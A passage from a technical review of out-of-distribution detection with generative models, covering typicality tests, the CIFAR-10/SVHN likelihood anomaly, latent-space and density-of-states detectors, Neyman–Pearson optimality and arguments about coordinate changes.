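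Ahmed and Singh point out a paradox in all such methods. Plain sampling from a language model already produces typical sequences, so there should be no need to steer it towards them. Their answer is that the model's typical set may differ from that of real language. They cite a theorem by Braverman and colleagues for texts of T tokens from a vocabulary of size M. If the model's KL divergence from real text is below Tε, the gap between its average negative log-likelihood on real text and its own entropy is at most

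√(2ε(T + 1)) (T log M + log(1/ε))

With ε = 1/T, the total divergence is below 1 nat for the whole text, but the theorem's limit on the gap exceeds T log M, the largest entropy any model could have. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee even for a very accurate model, though it doesn't show that the gap is large. Kamkari and colleagues measured the same kind of gap in image models by comparing a model's samples with real data.

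Ahmed and Singh's method, EPIC, estimates the entropy of the text that would follow each candidate token and uses it to adjust the token's probability. The aim is to match the uncertainty of real text over several future steps instead of one. In their tests on creative writing, summarisation and mathematical reasoning, EPIC did better than the common methods that cut off unlikely tokens.

The classical equipartition theorem does not cover language models because, as *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) notes, their output is neither stationary nor ergodic. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for perplexity, an inverse measure of likelihood per token, without assuming that tokens are nearly independent. At each step, the expected negative log-probability of the sampled token equals the entropy of the distribution it is drawn from, whatever tokens came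 before. Deviations from this expected value largely cancel over a long text, so the text's average negative log-probability per token stays close to the average entropy of those distributions.

Those entropies can differ between texts, so a model's texts need not have similar likelihoods. The same applies to autoregressive image models. Each generated image should have a likelihood close to the value implied by the entropies of the model's predictions for that image, even when likelihoods vary widely across images.

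*LLM Probability Concentration* measures the number of plausible outputs with a branching factor, the exponential of the entropy per token. A fair coin has a branching factor of 2, and the biased coin has one of about 1.75. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that alignment tuning, which trains a model to behave as its developers want, concentrates probability sharply near the start of the output. Yoshida and colleagues' argument implies that a rare bad output is then less likely to be the mode, because each of the fewer plausible answers has more probability. This may partly explain why Alpaca and Guanaco have fewer empty modes than LLaMA, along with their fine-tuning data, which always contained full answers.

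### Density under the true distribution

The searches show that the densest regions of trained models contain images unlike the models' samples. Sensor noise is one reason to think that the densest regions of the true distribution of photographs also contain images unlike real photographs. If every photograph is a clean scene plus independent Gaussian noise, removing the noise raises the true log-density by at most D/2 nats on average, or 0.72 bits per dimension. A perfect model would then also assign higher density to images smoother than any camera produces. But the high-density CIFAR-10 images gain between 1.8 and 4.2 bits per dimension, so sensor noise cannot explain most of the gap.

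Contamination could explain much more, as with stray house numbers in CIFAR-10. If one in a billion photographs in the population FFHQ was drawn from were badly out of focus, that rarity would lower the log-density of blurred images by only 0.00015 bits per dimension. Cameras do take blurred photographs, so it is quite plausible that blurred faces have a high true density. A high density is harder to justify for cartoons, which would have to enter by mistake or as photographs of drawings.

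In language, some bad modes come from the data. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ott and colleagues, in which models produced more degenerate outputs after training on added examples whose "translation" was a copy of the source sentence. But one-in-a-billion images would almost certainly be missing from the training set. So even if cartoons and blurred faces have a high density under the true distribution, a model could assign them the right density only by extrapolating from other images.

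## What typicality tests detect

A detector can flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, even if no one knows why some unfamiliar images have a high density. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test in 2019, and later detectors apply the same two-sided approach to other measurements.

### The 2019 test

The test decides whether a batch of M images could plausibly have come from the distribution that the model learned. It needs only their likelihoods, so it works with any model that provides them:

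1. Compute the negative log-likelihood of every training image and take the average, which serves as an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Draw M images at random, with replacement, from a held-out set of in-distribution images. Record how far their average negative log-likelihood lies from the entropy estimate, in either direction.
3. Repeat step 2 many times (50 in the experiments) and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the recorded distances.
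4. Flag a new batch if its average lies further from the entropy estimate than the threshold.

Statisticians call the resampling in step 2 the bootstrap. It uses held-out images because models often overfit and give their training images slightly higher likelihoods. The threshold should flag about 1% of in-distribution batches. With only 50 resamples, the 99th percentile is practically the largest distance recorded, so the threshold varies between runs. Nalisnick and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results:

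| Model and training data | Source of the batches | Flagged, M = 2 | Flagged, M = 10 | Flagged, M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
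| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Variational autoencoder, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| Variational autoencoder, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The typicality test therefore works on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the datasets that made the anomaly famous. It flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and every ten-image batch, while a one-sided likelihood threshold would have ranked most SVHN images as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images.

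The typicality test's worst failure was on NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. PixelCNN, trained on images of clothing, gave letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, so the test flagged them no more often than chance. With a variational autoencoder trained on the same clothing images, the test flagged almost every pair of letters. Whether letters count as typical therefore depends on the model as well as the images.

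Such a failure can persist no matter how much data the test uses. By the entropy identity from the discussion of simplicity, a batch's average negative log-likelihood approaches H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P) as the batch grows, where Q is the source of the batch and P is the model. The test compares this average with H(P). If Q has lower entropy than P and the divergence equals the difference in entropy, the two values match and even an infinite batch looks normal. Similarly, Nalisnick and colleagues say that the test eventually detects any source unless the source's typical set lies inside the model's.

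A typicality test using a Glow model trained on CelebA faces could not reliably reject CIFAR images, because their average likelihood nearly matched the training average and was even closer to it than that of held-out faces.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at 150 images per batch. A simple explanation is that the two datasets have nearly the same average likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues instead attribute the result to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but neither dataset contains the other. Both were selected from the same collection of 80 million small images, as Wang and colleagues mention. The subset explanation would also need CIFAR-100 to be the subset, since the condition requires the unfamiliar typical set to lie inside the model's.

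### Why single images are harder

If the log-likelihood of one image has standard deviation σ, the average over a batch of M images has standard deviation σ/√M, so a gap of g between two datasets' means is g√M/σ standard deviations of the batch average.

Under Glow, the average log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ by 1.075 bits per dimension. If the log-likelihoods are normally distributed, standard deviations of 0.62 for CIFAR-10 and 0.42 for SVHN reproduce both the AUROC of 0.075 that Choi, Jang and Alemi found with one-sided likelihood in 2018 and the 42% of pairs flagged in 2019. With these values, the typicality test would flag practically every batch of ten SVHN images, as it did, but only about 10% of single images. Distance from the average log-likelihood, used as a score for single images, would have an AUROC of about 0.85, compared with the measured value of 0.870 that Barkley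 and colleagues list for Glow. On the same assumptions, the 20% result for CIFAR-100 corresponds to a difference in average log-likelihood of only about 0.09 bits per dimension.

If the log-likelihoods of photographs clustered as tightly as those of a Gaussian with independent coordinates, their standard deviation would be 0.018 bits per dimension. The gap between photographs and house numbers would then be about 60 standard deviations, and a typicality test would work on single images without needing a batch. The weak results on single images are therefore evidence that house numbers do not lie outside the model's typical set the way the origin lies outside a Gaussian's.

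Batches also have to come from a single source. In a batch of ten, one image of a house number among nine photographs moves the average by only 0.11 bits per dimension, while the threshold would be about 0.51. A system that monitors for a broken camera might receive long runs of bad images, but one that monitors for rare anomalies usually won't.

Results for single images vary widely between models:

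| Trained on, tested on | PixelCNN++, Wang and colleagues | Glow, listed by Barkley and colleagues | Flow matching, *The Signal in the Noise* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.69 | 0.870 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.77 | 0.848 | 0.421 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.634 | 0.688 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.78 | 0.982 | 0.656 |

The figures are AUROCs for the distance between an image's log-likelihood and a central value. Wang and colleagues use the median as that value, and the others use the average. The score of 0.421 is worse than guessing because the faces' log-likelihoods cluster more tightly around the average than those of CIFAR-10's own test images, so the faces score as more typical of CIFAR-10 than the test images do.

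Adding the second threshold lowers detection scores where ordinary likelihood already works. For PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, the score fell from 0.88 with a one-sided test to 0.77 with a two-sided one. For a flow-matching model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, *The Signal in the Noise* reports a fall from 0.980 to 0.954.

The same work found that when a model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the OOD images came from SVHN, the two-sided score most strongly flagged CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. CIFAR-10 contained both the most likely and the least likely images in the comparison, so any test that flags extreme likelihoods will flag some CIFAR-10 photographs before most SVHN images.

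### Typical of the model or typical of the data

The test did worse when Nalisnick and colleagues estimated the entropy from the model's own samples instead of from its training images. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the share of 25-image NotMNIST batches that the test flagged fell from 100% to zero. For Glow trained on ImageNet, the share of SVHN pairs it flagged fell from 78% to 29%, although batches of ten were still easy to detect. The sample-based estimate did better only on pairs of MNIST digits.

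They attribute most of the loss to samples having more widely spread likelihoods than real data. But if only the entropy estimate changed, spread alone should hardly matter, because the test uses the average over many samples. A difference between the samples' average and the real data's average would matter a great deal. Suppose real images average 3.46 bits per dimension and the model's samples average 3.66. The test then needs a threshold of at least 0.20 to accept real images, so it also accepts every source that averages between 3.46 and 3.86, whatever the batch size. That would explain how detection of the letters could fall to zero and stay there.

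The two averages would be equal for a perfect model, so the drop in performance is evidence of model error. The successful version of the test measures resemblance to the training data rather than to the model's samples.

Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, studied the mismatch using a known true distribution, a mixture of 20 well-separated Gaussians in 100 dimensions. They fitted mixtures of the same form to samples from it by maximum likelihood, from five random starting points. Every fitted model could have matched the true distribution, but each used only about 12 of its 20 components and so put probability mass in the gaps between the real clusters.

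Each typical set was defined to hold about 95% of its own distribution's samples. Between 93% and 96% of the true samples were typical under each fitted model, but only 34% to 43% of the models' samples were typical under the true distribution. A test built on one of these models would have a normal false-alarm rate, so that rate would not reveal that the model was wrong. The test would also accept most points in the gaps, since the model itself produces them.

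Laine and Tomlin's remedy is to accept a point only if it is typical under all five models. They pooled samples from the five models, and 94.8% of those that passed this test were typical under the true distribution. The test still accepted 96.6% of samples from the true distribution. It works because the models made different mistakes. It would probably help much less with SVHN, because the five flow-matching models in *The Signal in the Noise* seem to make the same error on house numbers.

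The same difficulty affects WAIC, the ensemble score of Choi, Jang and Alemi. Nalisnick and colleagues failed to replicate the original result. In their experiments, SVHN scores overlapped with or exceeded CIFAR-10 scores, and neither changing the optimiser nor early stopping explained the discrepancy. Barkley and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.143 for this pair, compared with the original 1.00.

The gap between model and data seems to be even wider in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which have no usable likelihood of their own. In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) defined a likelihood for several GANs by assuming that Gaussian noise is added to every generated image, and used annealed importance sampling to estimate it. They estimated each GAN's entropy from its generated images and chose a threshold that would accept 95% of batches of 50 such images.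 For every GAN and dataset they tested, the average likelihood of the training images fell outside the accepted band. In some cases, SVHN images were closer to the band than the training images were.

This result depends on how Friedman and Weiss handled the noise. They set its variance to the average squared error of the GAN's closest reproductions of training images. A training image is therefore about as far from the nearest generated image as a noisy sample is from its clean version. But as they describe the procedure, they scored the generated images without adding noise. In the noisy model, a clean generated image is like the centre of a Gaussian, and its log density exceeds that of a noisy sample by roughly d/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. Some of the gap between generated and training images may come from the missing noise alone.

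The reconstructions are better evidence. A search through the GAN's latent space could reproduce the GAN's own images almost exactly, but the errors for training images were about ten times larger. The closest match to a photograph of a bird was often a realistic picture of a different bird. A GAN can therefore generate convincing images even though its distribution misses the images it was trained on. This is model error, and it is only weak evidence about whether those photographs are typical of the true distribution.

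### Tests in latent space

A flow allows another typicality test because it maps each image to a latent vector that should look like a draw from a standard Gaussian. The simplest version measures how far the vector's length is from √d, the radius of the shell. This test gave erratic results in Nalisnick and colleagues' comparison. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged 96% of pairs of NotMNIST letters but no batches of MNIST digits, even at size 25. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only 35% of SVHN batches at size 25, although it flagged 87% of pairs of ImageNet images, compared with 64% for the likelihood test.

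Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the likelihood test does better on digits because it also uses the flow's volume term. Wang and colleagues suspect that the shell test requires a much more accurate model than generating convincing samples does.

A latent vector can also have a normal length when parts of it do not. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) tried the shell test on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. For one type of attack on CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was only 0.511. When they split the latent vector into parts of 2,688 and 384 coordinates, each part had an abnormal length, but the deviations cancelled in the total.

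Their alternative uses the small errors that a computer makes when it runs a flow forwards and then backwards. The two maps should cancel exactly, but rounding errors grow where the flow stretches space sharply, which they expect to happen away from the data. The score is the distance between an image and its reconstruction. To strengthen it, they first move the latent vector z towards the shell by

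λ ((|z| − √d)/√d)²

where λ is a constant, set to 50 for CIFAR-10. An image with a latent length of 56.4, one unit outside the shell, moves by only 0.016. A strong adversarial example with a length of 63.9 moves by about 1.2, and this extra displacement adds to its reconstruction error.

For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over eleven kinds of anomalous input was 0.795 for the shell test, 0.949 for reconstruction error and 0.963 for the combination. For TinyImageNet, the averages over ten kinds were 0.887, 0.799 and 0.974. On ordinary photographs in the TinyImageNet tests, nearly all of the combination's performance came from the typicality penalty. On CelebA faces, for example, reconstruction error alone scored 0.467, the shell test alone 0.975 and the combination 0.956. Reconstruction error mattered most for the adversarial examples that the shell test misses. On one type of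 attack it scored 0.924 and the shell test 0.519, although on another the shell test alone reached 1.000. Osada and colleagues did not test SVHN, so their results do not show how the method handles the best-known case of the anomaly.

*The Signal in the Noise*, from May 2026, replaces the check on the latent vector's length with two stricter ones. If the vector is a draw from a standard Gaussian, its 3,072 coordinates should look like independent draws from a bell curve, so a single image provides a large sample. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the coordinates with that curve. A second statistic tests for correlation using the vector's power spectrum, which shows how strongly the vector varies at each frequency. It divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean, giving a ratio that is 1 for pure noise and rises when some frequencies dominate. The method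 converts both statistics to percentiles among held-out in-distribution images and takes the higher one.

Checks on how a vector's coordinates are distributed catch vectors that the shell test misses. For example, a vector with 55.4 in one coordinate and zero elsewhere has the right length, but its coordinates don't follow a bell curve. For a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.946 on SVHN and 0.671 on CelebA. For one trained on CelebA, it was 0.910 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on SVHN, compared with 0.688 and 0.656 for two-sided likelihood.

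The same study applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and snow, to CIFAR-10 images. The new method averaged 0.85, two-sided likelihood 0.69 and ordinary likelihood 0.59. The difference was clearest on JPEG compression, where the new method scored 0.97 and two-sided likelihood 0.44. On reduced contrast, however, two-sided likelihood scored higher, at 0.69 to the new method's 0.60.

A well-calibrated threshold guarantees this method's false-alarm rate even if the flow is inaccurate, but nothing guarantees that the method will catch a given anomaly. For example, a flow could map house numbers into a small ball around an ordinary noise vector in latent space. The ball would have negligible probability mass, yet the images would pass both checks. The method gets good results because trained flows happen to leave visible patterns when they map unfamiliar images to noise.

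### Other measurements of typicality

Wang and colleagues had used correlation as a sign of novelty in 2020. They thought it unrealistic to expect an imperfect model to turn images into fully independent values, so they tested a weaker property. An autoregressive model predicts each colour value from the ones before it. If the average predictions are right, the prediction errors have no correlation with one another, and after rescaling they form what statisticians call white noise. The test measures the correlation ρₗ between errors that are l positions apart and computes

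Q = d Σ ρₗ²

where the sum runs over L chosen values of l. For independent Gaussian errors, Q is close to L. A single correlation of 0.2 in an image with 3,072 coordinates adds about 123 to it. Wang and colleagues used only the values of l that compare pixels in the same column, because unfamiliar images leave the most structure there. For instance, when a model of CIFAR-10 predicts a CelebA photograph, the outline of the face remains visible in the errors.

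The test needs accurate predictions of the mean but not of the whole density, so it should be less sensitive to estimation error. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on SVHN was 0.83, compared with 0.69 for two-sided likelihood. With an autoregressive model trained on TinyImageNet, its AUROC on SVHN was only 0.62, compared with 0.93 for two-sided likelihood.

The most surprising result came from a version that predicts each value with a linear formula instead of a neural network. It scored 0.95 on SVHN, higher than the version that used PixelCNN++. Wang and colleagues concluded that the standard benchmarks mostly contain low-level differences in texture. They then compared CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 classes that contain no vehicles and no animals except insects. These classes differ from CIFAR-10 in subject but came from the same original collection. The linear version scored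 0.60 and the PixelCNN++ version 0.58, while a version that used the reconstruction errors of a variational autoencoder scored 0.84.

Density of States Estimation, or DoSE, which Morningstar and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how common a value is instead of how far it lies from an average. *The Signal in the Noise* describes the version for flows, which computes the log-likelihood, the latent log-density and the volume term for each training image. It fits a smooth curve to the distribution of each statistic, and an image scores as anomalous if its values fall where these curves are low. This helps when the likelihoods of ordinary inputs form several groups. In the earlier example of a Gaussian mixture with two levels of contrast, almost no samples have a likelihood near the entropy. DoSE would accept both groups and flag values in the nearly empty range between them, whereas a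 test centred on the entropy does the opposite.

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, Barkley and colleagues list AUROCs for DoSE of 0.955 on SVHN and 0.995 on CelebA. In *The Signal in the Noise*, DoSE scored 0.802 and 0.432 with a flow-matching model. The difference in models probably explains part of the gap, and how each team resized the CelebA faces may explain much of the rest.

SCOPED, the 2025 detector of Barkley and colleagues, uses two quantities from a diffusion model. One is the squared length of the score, |∇ log p|². The other is the curvature κ, which is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p along each coordinate. Integration by parts shows that their averages over samples from p are equal. SCOPED computes the ratio

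T(x) = |∇ log p(x)|² / κ(x)

For a Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate, the ratio equals |x|²/(dσ²), which is close to 1 on the shell and 0 at the centre. It is also close to 1 on both shells of the mixture with two levels of contrast, so a test based on the ratio can accept samples that one based on entropy would reject.

Even when the averages are equal, the ratio can differ from 1 for individual samples, and in practice its usual value varies between datasets and noise levels. Barkley and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the ratios of in-distribution images, as DoSE does, and flag images whose ratio is rare. They do this at two noise levels and keep the more anomalous result. The method takes about four passes through the network, while the other diffusion-based detectors they tested take ten to ten thousand.

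The SCOPED image experiments all use a single diffusion model trained on CelebA, even when CIFAR-10 or SVHN is the in-distribution dataset. In those cases, SCOPED tests whether an image produces the same ratio under a model of faces as images from the in-distribution dataset do. It cannot test whether the image is in the typical set of CIFAR-10 or SVHN, because the model has learned neither dataset. SCOPED's average AUROC over nine pairs of datasets was 0.892, compared with 0.832 for two-sided likelihood with Glow and 0.928 for DoSE.

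With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, the detectors compare as follows:

| Detector | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| White-noise test, PixelCNN++, Wang and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| White-noise test, linear, Wang and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| DoSE, listed by Barkley and colleagues | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| DoSE, *The Signal in the Noise* | 0.802 | 0.432 |
| SCOPED, Barkley and colleagues | 0.814 | 0.940 |
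| Latent normality and correlation, *The Signal in the Noise* | 0.946 | 0.671 |

Most of these detectors improve greatly on one-sided likelihood for SVHN, but no method is reliably best on both datasets. CIFAR-100 is much harder for them. In the comparison by Barkley and colleagues, two-sided likelihood scores 0.548, DoSE 0.571 and SCOPED 0.477, although the best method in their table reaches 0.830.

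### What success can prove

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath recognised in 2021 that a two-sided test can succeed even when the model's density estimate is wrong. The 2019 test works from Glow's likelihoods, so it flags the same 42% of SVHN pairs whether or not Glow's density for house numbers is correct.

The other tests that Nalisnick and colleagues ran support this reading. Student's t-test, which checks whether two sets of numbers have the same mean, flagged 44% of SVHN pairs and every batch of ten. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, flagged no pairs. But on the hardest ImageNet case in the table, it flagged 89% of CIFAR-10 batches of 25, while the typicality test flagged 74%. Neither test assumes anything about typical sets. They detect that the two datasets have different likelihoods, which researchers already knew from the 2018 histograms.

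Wang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their white-noise test. They argue that these models do in some sense "know what they don't know", since one can build a working detector from them. But a detector built from a linear formula also works, as does one built from a diffusion model trained only on faces. A detector can succeed because the two datasets have different textures, even if the density the model assigns to the unfamiliar one is badly wrong.

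An experiment needs a known true density to separate the explanations. To get one, Wang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution. They drew 80,000 images from it and used them to train PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, a type of network that outputs an unnormalised density. They made outliers by setting half of the autoencoder's latent coordinates to zero, which moves an image towards the dense centre of the latent Gaussian.

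These outliers had a higher true density than ordinary samples, so both trained models were correct to rank them higher. However, the energy-based model understated the difference, and its likelihoods for the two groups overlapped far more than the true densities did. Some energy-based models had previously looked better than other types because they gave real OOD images low likelihoods, but this experiment shows that low likelihoods for outliers can also be a mistake.

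The experiment proves that a dense, atypical region can cause the anomaly without model error. But its outliers were constructed to lie in such a region, so it does not show that images of house numbers lie in one under the distribution of real photographs.

A complementary experiment could leave a known gap in the training data, for example by removing the 10% of CIFAR-10 photographs with the smallest compressed files and training a model on the rest. If the population is defined by the same cut-off, its density is zero for every simpler image, so a model that still gave the removed photographs higher likelihoods than its training photographs would be wrong. The size of the difference in likelihood would show how far models extend the regularities of photographs into regions where they have no data. If the likelihoods of the removed photographs dropped sharply instead, estimation error would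 be a less convincing explanation for the high likelihoods of house numbers.

Better models could provide evidence in the other direction. In a perfect model, held-out images and the model's own samples have the same distribution of likelihoods, and held-out images map to latent vectors that look like Gaussian noise. If the anomaly were just as large in a model that passed both checks, errors in modeling ordinary photographs could not be the cause. Passing only the first check would be weak evidence, because Laine and Tomlin's fitted mixtures came close to passing a version of it even though most of their samples were atypical of the true distribution. Both checks would also miss a tiny amount of misplaced probability mass, because samples would almost never land there.

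## Whether typicality is the right criterion

Someone who knew the true distribution of photographs exactly would still need a rule for deciding which images to flag. Barkley and colleagues define a point as OOD if it lies outside the typical set, while Bishop's rule flags points with low density. If either rule fails when the true distribution is known, model error can't be the cause.

### The best test depends on the alternative

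Suppose in-distribution inputs have density p, unfamiliar inputs come from a known source with density q, and a detector must keep its false alarm rate within a fixed limit. Flagging a small region around x adds false alarms in proportion to p(x) and catches unfamiliar inputs in proportion to q(x). The best policy is therefore to flag the points where q(x)/p(x) is largest, as Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), this ratio is the best score whether one caps the rate of one error or weighs the two errors against each other, and only the threshold differs between the two cases.

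If q is constant, the ratio is proportional to 1/p(x), and the best test flags low density. Bishop justified his rule this way in 1994. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) add in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the rule then also achieves the highest possible AUROC. But a uniform draw from all possible 32-by-32-pixel images is almost certain to look like static, which likelihood does detect, as the 2018 experiments found. Images of house numbers are nothing like a uniform draw, so the lemma gives no reason to expect the same rule to detect them.

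For other sources, the best test can be the reverse of Bishop's. If p is a standard Gaussian and q is a narrower one with the same centre, q/p is largest at the centre, so the best test flags the inputs most likely under p. If q is wider, the best test flags the least likely ones. A typicality test is a compromise between the two. It would be optimal if q/p increased as an input's log-likelihood under p moved further from the in-distribution average, in either direction.

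How well the compromise works depends on the dimension. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, consider a very narrow one-dimensional Gaussian inside a standard one. Samples from the narrow Gaussian have a higher average likelihood under the standard one, which they call expected behaviour and not a paradox. The typicality test does little better than Bishop's rule here. Its score is |x² − 1|/2, which is 0.5 at the centre, and 16% of ordinary samples score higher. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags only points more than 1.96 from the centre, exactly as Bishop's rule does, and misses the narrow source completely. With eight or more dimensions, the test flags the centre at the same false-alarm rate.

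When unfamiliar inputs could come from any of several sources, usually no single test is best against all of them. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) makes this point about searches for new particles. Its method compares the density of known background events with the density of the collected data. With enough data, this is the best way to show that the data contain something besides background, but it is not the best test for any particular theory of what else they contain.

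Zhang and Wischik interpret many existing detectors as likelihood ratios with a stand-in for the unknown q. Each score in the table would be optimal if its stand-in were right. The last row applies the same reasoning to typicality:

| Score | Source it is best at detecting |
|---|---|
| Low likelihood | Uniform over the input space |
| Ratio to a background model, Ren and colleagues | Training data with random corruptions |
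| Complexity-corrected score, Serrà and colleagues | Images with probability proportional to 2^(−file size) |
| Uncertainty of a classifier's label | Training data, reweighted towards ambiguous images |
| Typicality | Training data, reweighted towards extreme likelihoods |

### A blind spot for every test

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that for any test of a single input, there is some out-of-distribution source it cannot detect, even with perfect knowledge of the in-distribution data. A test reduces each input to one number and compares it with a threshold. Unless almost every input gets its own number, one can build a source that produces each number as often as the in-distribution data do, but favours some inputs over others that share the same number. The test then flags inputs from this source exactly as often as in-distribution inputs at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5.

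Their example is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, where the log-density depends only on distance from the origin. One unfamiliar source draws a point from this Gaussian and flips the sign of its second coordinate if the two coordinates have opposite signs, so all its points fall in two of the four quadrants. Another moves each point to the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the origin. Both sources have exactly the same distribution of log-densities as the Gaussian, so no test based on log-density, including the typicality test, can detect them.

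Zhang and colleagues also state that the typicality test is no better than chance whenever the likelihood test is. This is true if "chance" means that OOD inputs and ordinary data have the same distribution of log-density, but it doesn't follow from an AUROC of 0.5. If half the OOD inputs have much higher likelihoods than ordinary data and half have much lower ones, a one-sided likelihood test has an AUROC of 0.5, but a typicality test can separate them from ordinary data almost perfectly.

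The theorem shows that every test fails to detect some source, but that source can differ from test to test. Checking whether the two coordinates are equal detects the diagonal source without error. The best possible test for the two-quadrant source has an AUROC of 0.75, because half of ordinary points fall in the same quadrants. Plotting a hundred points from that source would reveal it immediately, but their log-densities alone still would not.

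A detector can miss some sources without harm. For example, a source could draw photographs at random from a fixed collection of a billion real ones. Its distribution differs from that of all photographs, but no single image could reveal this, and few people would want a detector to flag it. The theorem therefore allows useful detectors if someone specifies which sources matter. It does rule out defending typicality, or any other criterion, as a test for inputs from every distribution other than the training distribution.

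### Swapping one sequence for another

The typical set contains nearly all the probability in a small number of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues argue that this cannot justify treating everything outside it as OOD, because other sets have the same property. For the coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time, the typical set includes the sequence whose first 75% of tosses are heads and whose last 25% are tails, but not the sequence of all heads. Replacing the first sequence with the second gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, because all heads is more likely. A detector based on this new set would accept all heads and reject the other sequence. Zhang and colleagues see no reason to prefer either set. The typical set is special only because its members are nearly equally probable, which detection does not require.

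One can reply that swapping a single sequence makes no difference if the aim is to detect a source concentrated near the mode. A faulty coin that lands heads 95% of the time almost always gives between 920 and 980 heads in 1,000 tosses. Both sets exclude all of those sequences, and the faulty coin produces the swapped one, all heads, with probability 5 × 10⁻²³. Zhang and colleagues accept that typicality tests have power against sources in regions of high likelihood and small total probability.

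The reply fails for a coin with heads on both sides, which produces only the swapped-in sequence. The argument also extends to much larger swaps. About 7 × 10¹³⁹ sequences of 1,000 tosses have at least 900 heads, far fewer than the 10²⁶³ or more in the typical set. Replacing an equal number of typical sequences with all of these again leaves the set's size unchanged and increases its probability, but the new set accepts nearly everything the faulty coin produces. Size and probability alone therefore can't show that a detector should reject dense regions.

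The case for rejecting sequences with 900 or more heads comes from the Neyman–Pearson argument. The ordinary coin produces such a sequence with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³³, so flagging them causes practically no false alarms and catches any source that usually produces them. This is a good reason to flag them if such sources are plausible. But the same reasoning supports flagging any other region that ordinary data almost never enter, including regions inside the typical set.

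Whether a point looks typical also depends on which feature is measured. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares two features of a high-dimensional Gaussian sample. Its distance from the origin concentrates near √d, and the average of its coordinates concentrates near 0. The origin is highly atypical by distance but typical by average. A random point on the shell of radius √d has an average close to zero, so the paper's claim that a point on the shell looks atypical by average is true only of certain points. One is the vector with 1 in every coordinate, whose average is 55 standard deviations from zero for d = 3,072. Requiring both features to be typical rules out both the origin and this vector.

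### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to using density itself to detect anomalies. An image file is one of many possible descriptions of a scene, and an invertible change of description loses no information. They propose as a principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether a detector flags an input should not depend on the description. Density violates this principle because a change of coordinates raises it where points are squeezed together and lowers it where they are spread apart.

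The exponential distribution gives a simple case, which Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, uses. Let x be positive with density e^(−x), so that values near zero are the densest. Now describe each value by y = e^(−x), which lies between 0 and 1. The change-of-variables formula divides the density by |dy/dx| = e^(−x), giving

p(y) = e^(−x) / e^(−x) = 1

so y is uniform and every value is equally dense. Using w = e^(−2x) instead goes further and reverses the original ranking, because the density becomes e^x/2:

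| Density measured in | x = 0.1 | x = 1 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.007 |
| y = e^(−x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w = e^(−2x) | 0.553 | 1.359 | 74.2 |

Typicality has the same weakness. In terms of x, the negative log-density is x itself and the entropy is 1 nat, so the most typical value is x = 1. In terms of y, the negative log-density and the entropy are both 0, so every point is typical for any ε, including x = 20, even though the chance of a value at least that large is about 2 in a billion.

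Le Lan and Dinh prove that such a change exists far more generally. If p is positive throughout a convex region, and s is any continuous score that stays above some positive number, one can make the density at every point equal s by changing a single coordinate:

z_D = ∫₀^(x_D) p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt

A change of coordinates can stretch or squeeze the last coordinate, x_D, by exactly the factor needed to give a cluster of ordinary inputs the lowest density.

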